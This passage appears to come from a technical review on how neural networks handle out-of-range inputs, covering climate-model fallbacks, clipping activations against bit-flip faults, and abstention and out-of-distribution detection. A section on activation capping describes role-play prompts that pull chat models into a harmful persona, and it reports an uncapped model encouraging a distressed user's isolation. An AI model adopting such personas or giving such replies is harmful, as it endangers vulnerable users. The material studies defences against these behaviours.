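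One simulated year is enough to show that the crash was avoidable and that the box performed very badly, but it is weaker evidence for small differences. In *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, four networks that differed only in their random seed had precipitation errors between 1.51 and 1.67 mm per day, a range of 0.16. Sanford and Clark's errors of 1.40 and 1.43 differ by only 0.03, so they can't establish which design is better.

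Sanford and Clark tried several detector settings on the same simulated year that supplied the training data. Other settings could work better in a different year, and a warmer climate would put more columns out of range. A simulation that is stable for a year also isn't guaranteed to stay stable for a decade, since learned schemes developed later for other climate models ran for more than a year before failing.

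### Hard switches and blends

A hard switch makes the correction jump between full strength and zero. Two nearly identical neighbouring columns can therefore get very different corrections, and a column near the cut-off can switch back and forth.

One alternative is a ramp. Let $z$ be the detector's score minus the cut-off. The correction has full strength when $z$ is above $\zeta$, none when $z$ is below $-\zeta$, and in between

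$$\eta = \frac{z + \zeta}{2\zeta}$$

With $\zeta = 0.5$, a column exactly at the cut-off gets half the correction, and one 0.25 below it gets a quarter. The ramp keeps part of the correction for some out-of-range columns and weakens it for some in-range ones.

Sanford and Clark tried three ramps with the SVM on temperature. The ramps gave temperature errors between 1.45 and 1.53 °C, compared with 1.58 °C for the hard switch, but slightly higher water vapour errors. The jumps from the hard switch mattered little in this model, but they could matter more in a controller, where a sudden change in output moves a physical part.

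Blending gradually from the learned component to the fallback adds a parameter to tune, the width of the ramp. If the fallback is slow, blending also loses much of the time that the learned component saves, because the software has to run both wherever it mixes them.

### A network that predicts its own error

Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, blend a network with a conventional scheme without a separate detector. Their network calculates the effects of convection, the rising air that produces thunderstorms. They trained it on data from one climate model and used it in another, ICON, so a distribution shift was certain.

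The network has two sets of outputs. One predicts the effects of convection, $\hat y$, and the other predicts the size of the error in $\hat y$. During training, the true error is known, so the second set can learn from it in the usual way. When the network is running in ICON, the software

1. averages the predicted errors over all outputs,
2. finds the average's percentile rank $q$ among the predicted errors on validation data,
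3. converts the rank into a weight $\lambda$, and
4. mixes the network's output with the conventional scheme's.

The last two steps use the formulas

$$\lambda = \frac{p_1 - q}{p_1 - p_0}, \qquad \hat y_{\text{mixed}} = \lambda\,\hat y + (1-\lambda)\,\hat y_{\text{conventional}}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are percentiles that the user chooses. The software sets $\lambda$ to 1 if $q$ is below $p_0$ and to 0 if $q$ is above $p_1$.

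With $p_0 = 10$ and $p_1 = 60$, the output comes entirely from the network when its predicted error is in the lowest 10%, and entirely from the baseline when that error is above the 60th percentile. At the 35th percentile, each supplies half of the output.

The next table shows the error in average precipitation at each latitude, in mm per day, compared with observations.

| Scheme | One-year run | 20-year run |
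|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.491 | 0.382 |
| Network alone | 0.600 | 0.459 |
| Blend, 10 to 60 | 0.387 | 0.380 |
| Blend, 10 to 80 | – | 0.375 |

In the one-year runs, the blend's error was 21% lower than the conventional scheme's, but over 20 years the advantage almost vanished. One likely reason is that Heuer and colleagues chose this blend from 181 candidate schemes because it had the lowest precipitation error in the one-year test. Over 20 years, the blend had a smaller average temperature bias than the conventional scheme (−0.26 °C compared with 0.5 °C), but the conventional scheme did better on some other measures.

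Noise added during training made the simulations stable; blending did not. The original versions became unstable after 1.5 to 3 years. Heuer and colleagues then continued the training with random noise added to the inputs. They increased the noise by 10% after each pass through the data, unless the network's $R^2$ (the share of variance it explains) had fallen by more than 0.2, in which case they reduced the noise by 10%. After this training, both the blend and the network alone ran for 20 years.

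### When the error estimate is out of range too

A predicted error is also an output of the network, so it isn't guaranteed to rise when the input is unfamiliar. If it reverts to its median on the validation data instead, then $q$ is 50, $\lambda$ is 0.2, and the network still supplies a fifth of the answer, however unfamiliar the input becomes.

Heuer and colleagues found a warning sign of this kind. The average weight for the 10-to-60 blend would have been 0.35 if the predicted errors in ICON had been distributed as they were in the validation data, but it was 0.67. The network was therefore more confident in ICON than in the model that supplied its training data. Some of that confidence may be justified, because ICON could produce more easy cases, but Heuer and colleagues suspect that the network was overconfident outside its range.

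Predicted error can also be high for familiar inputs. The network's weight was lowest in the tropics and over mountain ranges, and close to 1 near the poles. Tropical convection is hard to predict even when the training data contains plenty of it. A detector based only on inputs would accept those cases, while one based on predicted error can send them to the fallback.

Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that Sanford and Clark's separate detector may be more reliable on out-of-range inputs, but they find their own method easier to implement. A sensible combination of the two would set $\lambda$ to zero whenever an external detector rejects the input and use the predicted error to choose $\lambda$ otherwise, though neither paper tests this.

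Any fallback can also distort long-term trends. As the climate warms, the software may use the conventional scheme more often. Heuer and colleagues note that the two schemes have different biases, so part of a simulated change could come from the switch between them. Logging how often the software uses the fallback over time would at least reveal the problem.

### More training data

An engineer can also try to stop inputs from leaving the range. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, did this for a network that calculates how cloud droplets, rain, snow and ice form in ICON. They trained the same network on different amounts of data and measured how long each simulation lasted:

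| Training samples | $R^2$ on test data | Stable for |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 0.694 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 0.742 | at least 10 years |

An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed little of these differences. The 5-million-sample version explained almost as much of the variance as the final one, but its simulation steadily became too cold near the poles and too warm in the tropics until it crashed. Network size also mattered. With 20 million samples, the simulation lasted two months using a network of 6,712 parameters and the full decade using one of about 340,000.

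All the samples came from the same 12 days in January, so the larger sets covered rare conditions from those days but no new seasons. Sarauer and colleagues also added 2 million samples with unusually large rates of change. Adding too many made the network predict extremes too often, which destabilized the simulation again.

Even with the extra data, simulations crashed within days unless a rule prevented negative amounts of water. To run stably for ten years, they also needed a limit that kept the predicted rates of change within the range observed in training. These rules typically acted at fewer than 0.1% of grid points per step.

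The stable simulation was no more accurate than one using the conventional scheme. It overestimated cloud cover by 5 percentage points, compared with 1 for the conventional scheme, and took three times as long to run. After tuning, the two schemes matched observations equally well in January, but the network did considerably worse in July. Sarauer and colleagues suggest it had fitted January conditions too closely.

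Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, propose using such seasonal differences as a test. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly precipitation on data from the cooler season and tested them on the warmer one. They also trained the same designs on 1979–1988 and tested them on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs that did better across seasons also did better across decades. A team with a single year of data can therefore get some idea of whether its training range is wide enough.

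Compound parameterization can widen the range in a more targeted way. Every time the fallback runs, the software can save the input and the correct output as a new training example, so the examples come from where more training data is most needed. Krasnopolsky and colleagues suggest a short retraining once enough examples have accumulated. This wouldn't work directly for Sanford and Clark, because running their physics model doesn't produce the right correction.

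Another option is to use a different kind of model. *Robustness of Neural Network Emulations of Radiative Transfer Parameterizations* (2021) mentions a stable convection scheme based on random forests. A standard random forest averages values from its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of those values. Like clamping, this limits the damage from an extreme input but prevents the model from following a real trend beyond that range.

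### Inputs that stay in range

The range of an input depends on how engineers express it. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the amount of vapour can rise by roughly 30% in a climate 4 °C warmer. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold, changes much less. If a network uses relative humidity, its inputs in the warmer climate may mostly be similar to those in its training data.

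*CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) compared three sets of inputs for a network that calculates the effects of small-scale moist processes, including convection. The training targets came from a simulation of the present climate on an ocean-covered planet, and the test used a version 4 °C warmer. With raw temperature and water content as inputs, the average $R^2$ fell from 0.72 in the present climate to 0.26 in the warmer one. With two hand-chosen inputs, relative humidity and a measure of buoyancy, it fell from 0.72 to 0.46.

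CERA, the paper's own method, learns the transformation. One network converts the temperature and water content at each height into three numbers, and another reconstructs the original inputs from them, which keeps the three numbers informative. Two of the three go to the network that makes the predictions. Training also penalizes differences between the distributions of those two numbers in the present and warmer climates, measured by sorting the values from each climate and comparing them in order. CERA's $R^2$ was 0.75 in the present climate and 0.53 in the warmer one.

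If the penalty is too strong, the network can satisfy it by giving every input nearly the same code, which matches the distributions but discards the information. Liu and O'Gorman used the largest penalty that avoided this.

CERA needs examples of inputs from the warmer climate, though not the correct outputs. Climate simulations can supply these, but a team that wants protection against unforeseen conditions has no such examples to align. The transformation also has to preserve real effects of warming, such as heavier rain. CERA reproduced the increase in rainfall above 300 mm per day well, but it predicted too little rain between 40 and 300 mm per day and lost accuracy in the lowest layer of the tropical atmosphere.

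Liu and O'Gorman tested single predictions, without feeding them back into a climate model. Such a test reveals little about stability, as the crashes reported by Sarauer and colleagues show, so CERA's higher accuracy doesn't yet justify removing the detector and the fallback.

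## Limiting abnormal activations inside a network

Engineers can also limit activations inside a network so that one abnormal value can't dominate the output. Low-bit arithmetic clips activations as a side effect, but the limits in this section are added only for protection, and full-precision networks can have them too. Engineers use them against hardware faults, which produce meaningless values, and against unwanted behaviour in language models, where the unusual values carry information.

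### What a flipped bit does

Radiation or electrical leakage can flip a bit in a chip's memory. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, eight bits store the exponent. Flipping the highest of these turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, whereas flipping the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 by less than a millionth.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the image classifiers ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. They simulated weight faults, which damage a stored parameter, and neuron faults, which damage a single activation while the network is running. Flipping one randomly chosen bit made the networks misclassify 1.3% to 2.4% of the images they otherwise got right. Engineers call such errors silent data corruption because no error message appears.

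The limits came from running 143,000 training images through each network without faults and recording the smallest and largest activation at each protected layer. Across these layers, the largest values ranged from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 in VGG-16.

These limits detect faults very well, since about 99% or more of the silent corruptions pushed at least one activation out of range. An out-of-range activation is a less reliable sign of corruption for neuron faults. In VGG-16, only 78% of these cases led to a silent misclassification, so a system that stopped at every out-of-range activation would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

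### Replacing the damaged value

Geissler and colleagues compared five methods for replacing an activation that exceeds its limit $T$. Several of them use the feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces from an image.

- Ranger clamps the value to $T$.
- Clipper sets it to zero.
- FmapRescale shrinks the values above $T$ in proportion, so that the largest value in the feature map lands on $T$.
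- Backflip estimates the original value from the size of the damaged one.
- FmapAvg uses the average value at the same position in the layer's undamaged feature maps.

Backflip relies on the number format. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a value by $2^{128}$, while any other exponent flip multiplies it by at most $2^{64}$. A value above $2^{64}\,T$ must therefore come from a flip of the highest bit. The original was then below 2, so Backflip sets the value to 0. It sets values between $2T$ and $2^{64}\,T$ to 2, and values between $T$ and $2T$ to $T$.

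Suppose $T$ is 10 and one feature map contains a zero and three values above the limit:

| Method | 12 becomes | 5,000 becomes | $10^{30}$ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clipper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FmapRescale | almost 0 | almost 0 | 10 |
| Backflip | 10 | 2 | 0 |

FmapRescale gives the strongest signal to the most damaged value and nearly erases the 12, which is the most plausible of the three.

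For the main comparison, Geissler and colleagues flipped only sign and exponent bits, with one or ten faults per image. The table shows the rates of silent corruption:

| Method | Weight faults | Neuron faults |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, ten faults | at least 50% | at least 32% |
| Clipper | about 1% or less | under 0.5% |
| Backflip | about 1% or less | under 0.5% |
| FmapAvg | about 1% or less | higher, especially with ten faults |
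| FmapRescale | between FmapAvg and Ranger | highest of the five |
| Ranger | highest of the five, especially on VGG-16 and AlexNet | low, except on AlexNet |

### Why zero can beat the limit

A damaged activation carries almost no information about its original value, so the best replacement is the value it probably had before. Most activations are far below the layer's maximum, and zero is closer than the clamping limit whenever the original was less than half the limit. For example, if the original was 0.4 and the limit is 45, clamping leaves an error of 44.6, while zeroing leaves 0.4.

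Ranger and Clipper differ most in how they handle weight faults. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in the image, so one damaged weight can produce enormous values across a large part of a feature map. Ranger reduces all of these values to the maximum the layer produced on clean data. Clipper sets them to zero, as if the filter had detected nothing there, and image classifiers usually have enough overlapping filters to compensate.

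The argument fails if the large activation is genuine. With a limit of 45, clamping reduces a true value of 46 by 1, while zeroing reduces it by 46. Geissler and colleagues checked that no fault-free test image went out of range, but their ImageNet test had only 1,000 images, from the same source as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how zeroing affects unusual but valid images. Backflip seems the better choice where such images are likely, because it clamps values up to twice the limit and protects against faults about as well as Clipper.

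Range limits are less reliable against infinity and "not a number", which can appear when huge values are added. With ten weight faults, ResNet-50 produced such values on 15% of images without range limits and on 0.2% with them, but the rates for VGG-16 and AlexNet stayed at 22% and 26%. A test for values above $T$ is always false for "not a number", so it doesn't catch it. The software needs a separate check, with a second run or a fallback when the check finds such a value.

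Some misclassifications are more dangerous than others. On traffic-camera images, neuron faults most often made the network report "background", which could hide a pedestrian from a car that relies on the camera. Weight faults most often made it report "car". Clipper and Backflip prevented the most common dangerous misclassification in more than 99% of cases for weight faults and more than 91% for neuron faults.

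### Tighter limits and separate limits

*FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019) introduced zeroing, which sets activations above a threshold to zero. For each layer, the method starts with the largest observed activation and searches for a lower threshold that preserves more accuracy under simulated faults. It tries four evenly spaced thresholds, keeps the interval around the best one and repeats. The best threshold was always below the observed maximum, so zeroing a few genuine activations was worthwhile because it caught more damaged ones. The search needs a small validation set but no retraining.

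This protection kept AlexNet's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs at 69.4% when five in every ten million weight bits were flipped, compared with 51.2% without protection and 72.8% without faults. Even at a tenth of that fault rate, the worst of 50 unprotected runs had an accuracy of 13.7%, while the worst protected run stayed close to normal.

A single limit for a whole layer is too loose for many of its units. If one unit normally reaches 40 and another only 2, a layer limit of 40 lets through a damaged value of 30 from either. *FitAct* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) gives every unit its own limit. After ordinary training, a second stage adjusts only the limits, using a penalty that lowers them as far as accuracy allows.

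The advantage of separate limits appears at high fault rates. With three in every million bits flipped, VGG-16 kept 90.3% accuracy with separate limits and 61.6% with FT-ClipAct, while Ranger gave almost no protection. Separate limits add less than 12% to running time and less than 6% to memory. They also leave each unit less room for genuine extreme values, a drawback that would only show up in tests with unfamiliar inputs.

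### Damage that stays in range

Range limits can't catch a fault that produces a value within the normal range, and most faults in an 8-bit network do. Suppose a weight of 0.20 is stored as the integer 20, in steps of 0.01. Flipping its sign bit turns 20 into −108, so the weight becomes −1.08. That value is badly wrong but still within the format's range of −1.28 to 1.27.

In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) tested range limits on six small 8-bit networks that predict quantities such as house prices and the remaining life of jet engines. Over a wide range of damage, clamping reduced the total extra error by only 2% and Ranger by only 1%. A network that predicts a quantity is harder to protect than a classifier, because its output depends on the exact size of its activations, whereas a classifier's answer depends only on which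 class scores highest.

Their alternative looks for values that don't fit the others around them. During training, a penalty pushes each row of weights, and each layer's values before the activation function, towards combinations of 32 fixed cosine patterns. An undamaged row is then close to some combination of these patterns. When the network runs, the software

1. fits the patterns to the row,
2. measures how far each value is from the fit, relative to the largest value in the row,
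3. flags values that stand out clearly from the rest,
4. fits the patterns again without the flagged values, and
5. replaces the flagged values with the new fit.

The second fit is needed because the damaged value distorts the first. Replacing outliers with the row's median was simpler but gave higher errors on all six tasks.

The full method scored 0.71, partly because the network was trained with simulated damage. Switching on the repair in an already trained network reduced the extra error by 23% on average. The repair also wrongly flags about 9% of undamaged rows, which increases the normal error by 0.5%. More sensitive settings caught more damage but did worse overall.

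Whether the method is worth using depends on how much damage accumulates before the software reloads a clean copy of the weights. When at most 1% of the bits were damaged, a standard error-correcting code did better, with a median score of 0.49 compared with 0.76. Ma and Bloom cite a rate of about one flip per million bits per day in low Earth orbit. At that rate, 1% damage takes 27 years, so a satellite with room for the code's extra 12.5% of storage should probably use the code. The method needs no extra permanent storage, but it more than doubles the arithmetic and can't be added to a network after training. On one of the six tasks, predicting when boiling becomes dangerous in a reactor, the training it requires also raised the error by 12% when there were no faults.

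### Activation capping in language models

In language models, researchers have used a range limit to change behaviour instead of repairing damage. A chat model normally answers as a helpful assistant, but some conversations draw it into another character that is more likely to give harmful replies. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the model's activations that tracks this change. They averaged its activations separately for when it answered questions normally and when it played roles such as a ghost, a poet or a hacker. The Assistant axis $v$ is the normal average minus the role-playing average.

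The projection $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far an activation vector $h$ extends along that axis. A high value means that the model is behaving like its usual assistant. *Activation capping* keeps this number at or above a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau = 5$. The rule leaves an activation with a projection of 7 unchanged. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5. The "cap" is therefore a floor on the projection along $v$, and it leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Zeroing works well for flipped bits, but it would make little sense here because the component along $v$ carries information in every reply.

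Lu and colleagues chose $\tau$ by computing projections for 912,000 responses, some in the normal assistant style and some in other roles. Setting $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of these projections gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that this value is also close to the assistant's average projection, so the rule probably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly.

Capping helped only when it covered several layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

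The main test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a character who would comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a large effect for a change that needs no retraining, but the prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without capping, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold by comparing settings on these same tests, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

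Capping can also help when nobody is trying to misuse the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a conversation from the study between the model and a simulated user in distress, who wants to talk only to the model, forever. The uncapped model agrees and suggests leaving the world behind, while the capped model replies that isolation isn't healthy.

However, some requests call for a character other than the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that asking for a particular voice in creative writing also moves the model away from the assistant end. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, so capping could make a model worse at these tasks without affecting its scores.

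### A range calibrated only in English

Lu and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on English text. In November 2026, Yoo, Rozen and Harris reported in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* that these thresholds don't transfer to other languages. They translated a sample of the roles and questions into 30 languages and measured where Qwen 3 32B's ordinary replies fall along the English axis, using the same eight layers.

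Of the 31 languages, only English had an average above the threshold. Languages with the fewest pages on the web tended to be furthest below it. Suppose the threshold is 50 and ordinary replies average 52 in English and 40 in Swahili. Capping would then typically leave an English recipe alone but raise the value for a Swahili one by 10, even though nothing is wrong with the recipe.

The axis also differs between languages. Yoo and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate measurements of the same language's axis had a similarity of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, so random variation explains little of the difference between these two languages.

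The English direction works reasonably well in other languages. Yoo and colleagues added multiples of an axis to the model's activations while it responded to harmful role-play prompts in nine languages. Steering strongly towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the rate of clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one usually changed the rate by only about 2 percentage points. Recalibrating the threshold is therefore more urgent than recalibrating the direction.

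They did not test how capping affects replies in these languages. Capping might distort ordinary answers or make the model safer, since the model's normal state in less common languages is already closer to role-playing. AI models also produced the translations and scores, and no native speakers checked them.

A single lower threshold would be a poor compromise, because a floor low enough for Swahili would rarely take effect in English. Separate thresholds for each language are more promising, but the software would have to identify the language and handle conversations that mix several. A team that deploys capping should at least measure how often it changes ordinary replies in each supported language.

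### Clipping to recognize unfamiliar images

Limiting activations can also improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed in *ReAct* that unfamiliar images often produce very large activations in a few units of a classifier's next-to-last layer, which raise the class scores and make the classifier look confident. ReAct caps every activation in that layer at the same limit before computing the scores. This removes much of the classifier's false confidence on unfamiliar images and has little effect on familiar ones.

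The table shows how the limit affected a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The middle column is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted with a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

| Percentile used as the limit | Unfamiliar images accepted | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99th | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95th | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th | 31.4% | 73.8% |
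| 80th | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise, so they needed no realistic unfamiliar examples. Once the detector accepts an image, the software can avoid the small loss of accuracy by classifying the image with its original activations.

Clamping usually hides the evidence that an input was unusual, but here it helps because the detector would otherwise read large activations as confidence.

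Newer methods outperform ReAct used alone. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports an AUROC of 86.7 for ReAct on ImageNet with ResNet-50, and 88.5 for ASH, a later method that removes some activations and rescales the rest. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) cites a finding from work on SCALE, another successor, that truncating activations hurts detection and rescaling alone does better.

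However, ReAct is still useful as a component. *Catalyst* (2026) combines it with a scaling factor based on activation statistics from an earlier stage of the network. With one ResNet-18 classifier, ReAct alone accepted 29.8% of unfamiliar images, while the best combination accepted 13.2%.

These methods may not carry over to transformers. SCALE assumes that activations are never negative. This holds for the layer it uses in a ResNet, but not in many transformers. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a transformer called Swin-T on ImageNet, where the classifier's plain confidence had an average AUROC of 82.5. SCALE scored 71.1 and ASH 45.4, which is worse than guessing. An engineer should compare any such method with plain confidence on their own network before relying on it.

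## Abstaining and handing over

Abstaining on an out-of-range input avoids the network's error, but the fallback takes time or money and makes its own errors. A good abstention rule has to weigh these drawbacks against the error it avoids.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a classifier's wrong answers cost 1, its correct answers cost nothing and abstaining costs $c$. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$. Abstaining is cheaper when $1-p$ is greater than $c$, so the system should abstain when

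$$\max_k P(k \mid x) < 1 - c$$

This is Chow's rule (Chow, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, 1970). For example, if a wrong diagnosis costs £1,000 and a specialist's review costs £50, then $c$ is 0.05 and the software should refer every case in which $p$ is below 95%. With only two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the software never abstains if a referral costs more than half as much as an error.

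A network can also learn the value of abstaining. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward for each possible answer and for abstaining. The reward was 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 80%.

This design uses the network's drift towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that reverts to its training averages will abstain. Kang and colleagues report that this worked surprisingly well, but it protects only against inputs that cause the drift.

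### Coverage and selective risk

A system that abstains needs two measures of performance. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that it answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a classifier processes ten inputs:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

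If the classifier answers all ten inputs, coverage is 100% and the risk is 30%. With a threshold of 0.80, it answers seven inputs and gets one wrong, so coverage is 70% and the risk is 14%. A threshold of 0.90 gives 40% coverage and no errors. But a stricter threshold doesn't always reduce the risk. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.86 removes two correct answers and keeps the wrong one, so the risk rises to 20%.

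The *risk-coverage curve* plots risk at every level of coverage, and the area under it summarizes how well the confidence scores rank the answers. Here the area is about 0.13. It would be 0.06 if the three wrong answers had the lowest scores, and 0.30 on average if the order were random.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) extends these measures to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It calculates coverage from the familiar inputs alone and counts any answer to an unfamiliar input as an error. If we add two photographs of unknown objects, with confidences of 0.96 and 0.75, to the ten inputs above, a threshold of 0.80 still gives 70% coverage, but the risk rises from 14% to 25%. Counting these answers as errors makes sense when the correct class isn't among the options. It would be too harsh for a network that predicts a quantity, because a forecast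 for a 46 °C day may be accurate even if the training data ended at 40 °C.

### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a 2000 study of remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer minimizes expected loss when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

Those errors can be much larger out of range, because the network learned its probabilities from data inside the range. Suppose it reports 98% confidence on out-of-range patients, but only 60% of its answers are correct. Each answer then has an expected cost of £400, eight times the cost of the specialist's review, yet Chow's rule accepts them all. A stricter threshold may not help, because ReLU networks can give almost 100% confidence on inputs far from the training data.

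A detector can catch some of these inputs, but an unusual input doesn't always lead to a wrong prediction. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a network's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Two networks trained on the same data can be correct on different inputs, so the ideal abstention rule depends on the network as well as the data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, recommend separate monitors for three problems: operating conditions that the designers excluded, inputs unlike the training data, and signs that the network is making an error. They apply this to a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing.

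Robot experiments show that a network can still act correctly on unusual inputs. *VLA-Scope* (2026) tested a network that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, with 200 trials for each kind of change to the scene. The robot failed in 27.5% of trials when the layout changed and in 77.5% when the camera changed. Refusing to act whenever the layout changed would therefore have stopped the robot from completing nearly three quarters of those tasks.

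A second component predicted whether each attempt would fail. Its AUROC (where guessing gives 50) was 68.5 after 10 actions and 85.0 after 60. Waiting improved the prediction but left less time to hand over.

In some fields, detectors hardly predict errors. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on networks that predict the properties of materials. The average AUROC was only 55.3, even when the best detector of the strongest type was chosen separately for each test. Using the detectors to decide when to abstain closed at most 37% of the gap between random and perfect abstention.

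In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) compared two kinds of score on EEG recordings, which measure brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. One came from a classifier that makes a diagnosis, and the other from a generative model, which learns what normal recordings look like without using diagnoses. To create unfamiliar inputs, they altered recordings in ways that can happen in a clinic, such as swapping electrodes, changing the sampling rate or applying the wrong filter.

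The classifier's scores mostly failed to identify the altered recordings, while the generative model's did much better, especially when the changes were severe. Yet both scores predicted how accurate the diagnoses would be, because many errors came from difficult patients whose recordings were ordinary. A clinic would miss many of those patients if it used only the generative model, and many of the swapped electrodes if it used only the classifier's confidence.

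### The critique of out-of-distribution detection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no adjustment can fix detectors built on an ordinary classifier. These detectors use distances between inner activations, which show only whether the activations are unusual, or low confidence, which shows only that the network can't choose between the classes it knows. Neither establishes whether an input comes from a different distribution.

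In one experiment, a network was trained to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the network's activations, detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 53.7, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had learned features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs have almost the same ones.

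They also trained a simple classifier on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even this classifier couldn't completely separate the two groups. With the largest image model they tested, its AUROC was more than 5 points below a perfect 100, and they argue that no detector using the same activations could close that gap.

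Irrelevant features caused further errors. Keeping only the most useful directions in the activations raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

Confidence was also a flawed signal for when to abstain. Across 14 image classifiers, confidence cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Ordinary photographs that contained several objects got low confidence because more than one label was correct.

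Li, Lu and colleagues tested the usual remedies too:

- Combining distance and confidence helped on some datasets but not consistently.
- Methods that measure uncertainty about the network's own parameters, such as training several networks and comparing them, can get worse with more training data. The uncertainty shrinks, but unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar.
- Adding an "other" class worked only for objects similar to its training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, the network recognized bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice.
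- Training the network to be uncertain about a collection of outliers lowered its accuracy on altered images by more than 10%.

Generative models don't solve the problem either, because an input's probability under the training distribution doesn't show how much more likely it is under some other distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar readings follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings flags any reading far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 85.5. Flagging only high readings gives 92.1, but that requires knowing which side the unfamiliar readings lie on.

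Part of this critique matters less for abstention, because a photograph with two plausible labels may well be worth referring to a person even though it isn't out of distribution. A confident wrong answer about a dog is a problem whether the goal is to abstain or to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The critique also doesn't apply to a simple range check, because software can establish with certainty that 46 is more than 40, although this doesn't show whether the forecast is wrong.

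Researchers also disagree about changes that leave the correct answer the same, such as image noise or a different hospital's scanner. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that it is often better for a network to handle such a change than to flag it. In response to this general view, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some of these changes take inputs outside the conditions in which the network is reliable, and that the system should then discard the prediction. Both positions are reasonable, and a team can choose between them by measuring the network's accuracy under each change it expects.

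Some apparent detector failures are errors in the tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated an AUROC of 32.6, far worse than guessing, and found that the supposedly unfamiliar class was in the training data. Removing the class and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 91.1. The main critique still held in clean tests, where a classifier with labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs had an AUROC between 87 and 100, and no detector without such examples matched it.

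### Combining both signals

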